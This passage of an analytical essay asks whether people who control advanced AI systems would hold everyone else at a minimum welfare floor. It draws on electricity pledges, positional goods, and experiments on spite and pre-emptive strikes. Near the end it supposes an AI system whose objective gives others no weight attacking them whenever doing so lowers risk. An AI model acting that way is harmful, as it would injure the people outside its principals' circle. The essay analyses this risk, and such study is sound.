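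Even a company with an accurate reputation may have little reason to go far above the minimum. If customers only want to avoid the worst firm, each company needs to be just slightly better than the worst. Past some level of decency, doing more brings no further reward, so the company behaves as if that level were a floor.

### The electricity promises

Electricity is a fairly good test of whether reputation restrains companies, because households see their bills and the companies building data centres need public consent. Towns can refuse planning permission, and state regulators can change the rates that large customers pay. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity to keep its data centres from raising other customers' prices. In February, Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need and to cover price increases they cause for consumers.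 In March, Amazon, Google, Meta and other technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the additional power supply and grid infrastructure their data centres require.

These promises set a floor, because a company that keeps them leaves households no worse off than they would be without its data centres. It doesn't have to make electricity cheaper, even where it could do so easily. The public was angry about rising bills, so a promise to stop raising them is enough to remove most of the pressure.

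The pledges are mainly political commitments and are harder to enforce than contracts with utilities or rates set by state regulators. Ohio's regulator, for example, decided in 2025 that large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they say they need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The rule protects other customers if a company abandons its plans after the utility has built new power lines. Because it sets a fixed legal minimum, a company that uses less than 85 per cent and wants to minimise its spending will pay for exactly 85 per cent.

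It is much harder to establish whether the companies have delivered. A household can see that its bill went up, but not how much of the increase a data centre caused. Even specialists disagree about whether data centres have raised or lowered household rates. A company that accepted Watten and colleagues' estimate that data centres lowered rates could say it owed households nothing.

Capacity charges in the region of the grid operator PJM are a harder case. Monitoring Analytics attributed $6.3 billion of the charges in PJM's latest auction to data centres. That is how much data centres added to the total, so it indicates how large a full repayment could be. It doesn't measure how much their owners have repaid to other customers, so we can't use it to tell whether anyone has kept a promise.

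A company that starts paying when its data centre connects to the grid would also not cover earlier charges caused by the forecast of its demand. If the data centre is never built, it may be unclear which company made the pledge. Monitoring Analytics' proposal for a separate auction would address these problems better than a pledge, because data centres would have to buy their own capacity and other customers would not need to prove who had raised their bills.

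The promises do show that large companies respond to public pressure. But the companies made them while voters, regulators and local governments could still obstruct their plans, and when paying for electricity was a small sacrifice compared with losing time in the race to build AI. Principals who no longer needed anyone's permission would lack that reason to make such promises.

### What if the principals controlled enforcement, information and force?

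Legal duties protect others only if somebody enforces them against the principals. After Wang Mang seized the Chinese throne from the Han dynasty in 9 CE, he tried to reduce inequality in landownership. Alfani and colleagues attribute the failure of his reforms largely to resistance from the great landowning families and from their relatives among the local officials who had to carry out the reforms.

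Those who control the law can also use it to hold others down. Irarrázaval compares American states in 1935, when Southern states still kept most Black citizens from voting and discriminated against them in work and education. In Mississippi and South Carolina, where slavery had been most common in 1860, the richest tenth received a smaller share of income than in any other state. These two states looked equal because they were poor, but the richest tenth received a larger share of income above subsistence in the former slave states than in states such as New York.

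Control of information would weaken reputation in the same way. If the principals' system ran the news services and produced the economic statistics, others would know about their own hardship but might not know how common it was or what had caused it. They would also find it harder to organise. Once the principals controlled robots that could police a country without human soldiers, they would no longer have to worry that soldiers might side with a revolt.

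Principals might still put pressure on one another. If several groups controlled separate AI systems, one might support outsiders to weaken another, or might want a reputation for keeping its promises. Lizzeri and Persico's mechanism could also still work, since it depends on disagreements within an elite, not fear of the poor. If the principals couldn't agree on how to divide favours, they might prefer clean air or public health programmes that also benefited outsiders. A single united group would lack these incentives.

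The principals could also commit to a welfare floor while others still had some power. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, rulers had to share the vote because nobody would believe a promise of future payments. A powerful AI system might make such a promise believable, if its designers built in a generous floor that the principals could not later lower. This would protect others after they had lost the ability to revolt. But it would also remove the reason for giving them the vote, because the principals could prevent revolt by guaranteeing a minimum and keep control of everything above it.

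## When do principals gain from others having less?

More supply can end a shortage of electricity or memory chips, but it can't satisfy principals who want the best land, a higher rank than other people, or safety from anyone who might challenge them. What others have can make these principals worse off even if they have no use for it. They would gain even if others' surplus were destroyed, whereas principals who only want more resources gain by taking it for themselves.

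### Land and other goods in fixed supply

Suppose there are 1,000 hectares of land for sale and everyone spends a fifth of their income on it. The price adjusts until buyers take all of it, so each group's share of the land equals its share of total income. If the principals have an income of 900 and others have 40, the principals get 957 hectares. If others' income rises to 100, the principals get only 900 hectares.

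The others' extra 60 took nothing from the principals, who still have 900 to spend, but it raised the price of land by about 6 per cent. To get 95.7 per cent of the land again, the principals would need an income of 2,250, so they would have to gain 1,350 to offset the others' gain of 60.

How much the principals mind others having more depends on what else they want. Their spending fits a formula in which satisfaction is 0.2 times the logarithm of their land plus 0.8 times the logarithm of everything else they buy. If that formula is right, they would give up nearly 14 units of income to keep others at 40.

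The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He included goods that are scarce by nature, such as land with a fine view, goods that get worse as more people use them, such as a quiet suburb, and senior jobs, since a hierarchy has only so many places at the top. Growth can give everyone more clothes but not a secluded house by the lake, so Hirsch expected people to compete harder for positional goods as they grew richer. On that view, principals who already have everything a factory can make would care more about the land that others hold.

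The land example assumes that the principals still have to buy the land. If they already own all of it, richer outsiders are better customers, and the principals can raise the rent or refuse to sell. Others' wealth hurts principals when they want land that somebody else owns, or when somebody might outbid them for it. Today other people own a great deal of land, and owners who are short of money are more likely to sell it.

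Principals who want as much land as possible do best with others exactly at the floor, because the less others have, the more land is left for the principals. Someone who wants one particular beach house only has to outbid everybody else. Suppose nobody will spend more than a tenth of their income on it. A principal with 900 gets the house for just over 10 if the richest rival has 100, and for just over 4 if that rival is held to a floor of 40, a saving of 6. But if another principal with 900 wants the same house, the price is about 90 however little the others have, so holding them down saves nothing.

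### Do people want to be richer than others?

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both. About half chose the lower income. Respondents cared most about relative position when the choice involved attractiveness or praise from a supervisor, and least when it involved holiday time.

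Another version of the survey multiplied all four incomes by four. The share choosing the lower income was 33 per cent with the original figures and 48 per cent with the larger ones. This suggests that people may care more about rank as they get richer, in which case rich principals would be less likely to lose interest in staying ahead.

The same design gives lower figures in a broader population. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, surveyed 1,552 people in Germany and added the option of stating no preference. Of these, 32.8 per cent preferred to receive €3,000 a month while others received €2,000, rather than €4,000 while others received €6,000. The share preferring a relative advantage was 25.3 per cent for working hours and 16.4 per cent for debt. People who often compared themselves with others were more likely to prefer the lower income. A Swedish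 survey by Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, quoted in the blog post *Mea Culpa*, found that people cared a lot about relative position in income and cars, but not in leisure or car safety.

These surveys are weak evidence about principals because respondents chose between being ahead and being behind. Someone who took the lower income may only have wanted to avoid being poorer than everyone else. Principals are already far ahead, and the surveys did not test whether people in that position would give up income to widen the gap.

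Some economists doubt that the answers mean much at all. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that responses depend on how the survey is built and how much respondents know, and that people's real choices show an interest in real income. Caplan (2025), in *People Barely Care About Relative Income*, takes a similar view. A commenter on *People Barely Care About Relative Income* adds that if people cared much about being richer than their neighbours, more of them would move to poorer neighbourhoods. But people do seem to favour such places to some extent, according to earlier research cited by Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*

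### Are people less happy when their neighbours are rich?

In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), Erzo Luttmer studied people's actual circumstances rather than imaginary choices. He matched data from a national survey that had interviewed about 10,000 Americans twice with average earnings in their local areas. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours reported being less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same drop in happiness as a similar fall in a person's own income. The link was stronger for people who spent more time with their neighbours, as one would expect if they were comparing themselves with them.

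A later test with Gallup data, *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016), complicates this result. Well-being was higher among people whose postcode areas had higher median incomes, but lower among those whose wider metropolitan areas did. Rich neighbours may pay for better schools and parks, while a rich region has higher living costs. Part of what looks like envy could therefore be the effect of those living costs, as in the land example. *Are Positional Externalities Different?* similarly argues that others' spending imposes large economic costs as well as causing bad feelings.

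People can also resent those who are richer without taking pleasure in others being poorer. In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Employees who earned less than the median for their unit and occupation became less satisfied with their pay and jobs, but those above the median became no more satisfied. If principals resemble the better-paid employees, they would gain nothing from knowing that others were at the floor. However, learning that a colleague earns slightly less is a weak test of what somebody might feel about owning most of an economy.

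Bottan and colleagues measured how much income people would give up to improve their relative position. They showed 4,934 Americans pairs of situations that differed in the person's own income, the country's average income, and what others believed the person earned. To discourage modest-sounding answers, the main version paid participants a bonus for predicting what most people would choose. The answers implied that people would give up 0.164 per cent of their own income to lower the average by 1 per cent.

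For principals with 900, that is about 1.5 units. If others have 100, the principals would pay 1.5 units to destroy one of theirs. This extrapolates the result a long way, because incomes in the experiment ranged only from $10,000 to $60,000. The result is also an average, and some participants would have paid to make other people richer, perhaps because richer neighbours can support better public services.

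Participants most wanted to look rich. They would give up 0.259 per cent of their income for others to believe they earned 1 per cent more, and privately being richer than others was at most 19.3 per cent as important to them as being seen as richer. A principal with this preference gains more from appearing 1 per cent richer than from making others 1 per cent poorer, and could use the AI system to look richer. But making others poorer would still help, because the principal's same fortune would look more impressive.

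### Small amounts of spite add up

In Christiano's example, each noble cared very little about any one peasant, but a system that added up the nobles' concerns would give the peasants a lot. Spite adds up in the same way. In the worked example with k = 10, the principals did best when others had 100, well above the floor of 40. Now suppose that a thousand principals share the system, and each values a one-unit loss to others as much as a 0.001-unit gain for themselves. Their combined spite has a weight of 1, which lowers the level they prefer for others from 100 to 25. Since that is below the floor, others end up with exactly 40.

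The principals now have 186.5 units between them instead of 200. Each gives up 0.0135 units but gets satisfaction worth 0.06 from seeing others lose 60, so all of them prefer the new plan. Any combined weight above 0.58 would have pushed others to the floor, even though this leaves the principals with fewer resources.

Even a system that counted everyone's satisfaction equally could favour the better off. Grodner and Kniesner (2008), in *Distribution of Wealth and Interdependent Preferences*, model a planner who divides wealth between two workers to maximize the sum of their satisfaction. If the worker with the higher wage envies the other's leisure, the planner may do best by moving wealth from the low-wage worker to the high-wage one. The result comes from simulations with chosen numbers, so it shows only that this can happen. The economist John Harsanyi argued that such sums should leave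 out envy and malice, and the designers of an AI system could follow that advice, though principals who cared about rank might object.

### Paying to make others poorer

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, tested spite with real money. They put 116 people into groups of four, and each player made bets over ten rounds. Two players in each group, picked by alphabetical order of surname, had more to bet with and received an extra gift. These two entered the next stage with about £11 on average, and the other two with about £6.

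Players could then anonymously destroy, or "burn", one another's winnings. They gained no money by it and paid between 2p and 25p for each pound they destroyed. Even so, 62.5 per cent of them burned somebody's money, and the average player lost 48.7 per cent of their earnings. The price had no clear effect on how many players burned money, although they destroyed less at 25p. The experiment had a floor, since everyone received £3 for taking part and no balance could fall below zero, and just over a quarter of the players ended up at that floor.

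But players mostly burned the money of richer players, and the disadvantaged players especially targeted money that others had received as a gift. This looks more like anger at unfairness than a wish to keep poor people poor. Of the advantaged players who burned money, only about 15 per cent burned at least as much from the disadvantaged as from each other. Some advantaged players were retaliating in advance. One wrote "So I fried them first", expecting the others to attack.

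Later experiments confirm that people destroy others' money, but give little support to the idea that those who are ahead enjoy doing so. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combines 95 studies with 24,086 participants. People reduced someone else's earnings in about 30 per cent of the cases where they could, and did so less often when luck had given them an advantage over the other player. Its supplement reports a rate of 22 per cent in money-burning games and 33 per cent in "joy of destruction" games, where everyone starts with the same amount, so inequality is not the only reason people destroy others' money.

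The most common reason players burn others' money may be that they expect others to burn theirs. Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, paired students, gave them 60 Czech crowns each, and let each destroy half of the other's money for free. The students also decided what they would do if they knew their partner's choice, and whether they would burn the money of a richer partner who could do nothing to them.

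| How the 300 students behaved | Share |
|---|---|
| Never burned | 45.3% |
| Burned only if the partner burned | 45% |
| Burned to make earnings equal | 6% |
| Always burned | 1.7% |
| Inconsistent | 2% |

If only 1.7 per cent of principals were spiteful, their wishes would probably have little effect on a system that served all principals. That would change if one of them controlled the system alone. Acting as a group can also make people more destructive. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) describes experiments by Bauer and colleagues in which the rate of destruction rose from about 4 to 13 per cent when people decided as a group and nobody could tell who was responsible. The rate fell again when people's actions were visible or they had to justify them. Principals who leave decisions to a shared AI system might also feel less responsible.

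### Others' resources as a threat

Principals who feel no spite may still want others to be poor because wealth brings power. People with money can hire lawyers, fund political campaigns, buy weapons or build a rival AI system. Making people better off may reduce their wish to revolt, but it also gives them more resources for a revolt.

Suppose the principals have 900 and each side's chance of winning a conflict is proportional to its resources, a common assumption in economic models of conflict. Others win 10 per cent of the time if they have 100 and 4.3 per cent of the time if they have 40. These are the same percentages as in the land example, because one side can gain control, like land, only if the other loses it.

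If the principals would lose everything in a defeat, their expected loss in a conflict is 90 when others have 100 and 38 when others have 40. Pushing others to the floor of 40 therefore reduces the principals' expected loss by about 52 if a conflict is certain, and by about 0.05 if the chance of one is one in a thousand. Even for the smaller gain, an optimizer would push others to the floor unless it had to give up more than 0.05 to do so.

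Experiments suggest that fear can make people far more aggressive than spite does. Jeon and Mago describe Abbink and de Haan's first-strike game, in which two players earned money over several rounds and could pay to "deactivate" each other, which destroyed the target's savings, reduced their future earnings and left them unable to strike back. The deactivation rate was 77.8 per cent when both players could strike and zero when only one could. Most of the strikes came in the first round. In a simpler version by Simunovic and colleagues, about half of the participants struck when both could and 4 per cent when only one could. When they could defend themselves instead, most of those who had struck chose defence.

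Jeon and Mago report higher rates of one-sided attack, 11 and 15.5 per cent, in two other experiments where the victim could do nothing. Still, the results suggest that human principals would be less dangerous to others once they felt completely safe, and most dangerous while each side could still hurt the other. An AI system might not share the restraint of the players who left a helpless partner alone. If its objective gave others no weight, it would attack whenever the reduction in risk outweighed the drawbacks to itself.

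Principals can sometimes be secure without holding others at the floor. If nobody with less than 60 could build an army or a rival AI system, pushing people from 59 to 40 wouldn't make the principals any safer. Security also depends on which resources others have, so principals could let them have excellent food, housing and medical care while denying them computer chips and weapons. Others would then live well above the floor but have no power to defend what they had.

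This protection fails if the principals want to be as safe as possible, because almost anything might help an opponent a little. Healthy, educated people with free time are better at organising, and they can sell a comfortable house to buy something more dangerous. Others also can't easily commit to never using their wealth against the principals, since they may change their minds once they are stronger.

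### Could principals stay ahead without holding others down?

People mostly compare themselves with those near them, so a billionaire may care about other billionaires and hardly think about anyone else. Luttmer's finding about people who socialise with their neighbours supports this. But competition among principals can still hurt outsiders. If two owners with separate AI systems each want to be the richer one, neither ever has enough, and each can use whatever outsiders hold above the floor. Outsiders then end up at the floor because their resources help the owners compete, even though neither owner is comparing himself with them.

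A single system that added up the two owners' satisfaction would have no reason to run that race, because one owner's gain in rank would be the other's loss. But any wish they shared to rank above outsiders would not cancel out. And if the principals want outsiders' land or fear their power, they can gain from outsiders having less, regardless of whom they compare themselves with.

Principals can also keep a lead by gaining more themselves instead of pushing others down. How well this works depends on the kind of lead they want.

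| What the principals want | Needed when others have 40 | Needed when others have 100 |
|---|---|---|
| To have more than others | Just over 40 | Just over 100 |
| To be 860 ahead | 900 | 960 |
| To have 95.7% of the total | 900 | 2,250 |
| To have the largest possible share | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

Principals with 900 who only want to be ahead can let others have 100, or even 800. Those who want a fixed lead or a fixed share can let others rise as long as they can grow fast enough themselves. But for principals who want the largest possible share, growth never removes the reason to hold others down. With 9,000, they have 99.6 per cent of the total if others have 40 and 98.9 per cent if others have 100. The difference is much smaller than it was at 900, but they would still prefer the higher share.

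Some kinds of status also require other people to do well. A chess champion needs strong opponents, and an artist may want an audience with the education and leisure to appreciate the work. Hegel argued in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) that a master gets no satisfying recognition from a slave. But principals can get much of this competition and recognition from one another, and a champion needs only a few good opponents. A system could raise several thousand talented players and critics well above the floor and leave everyone else on it.
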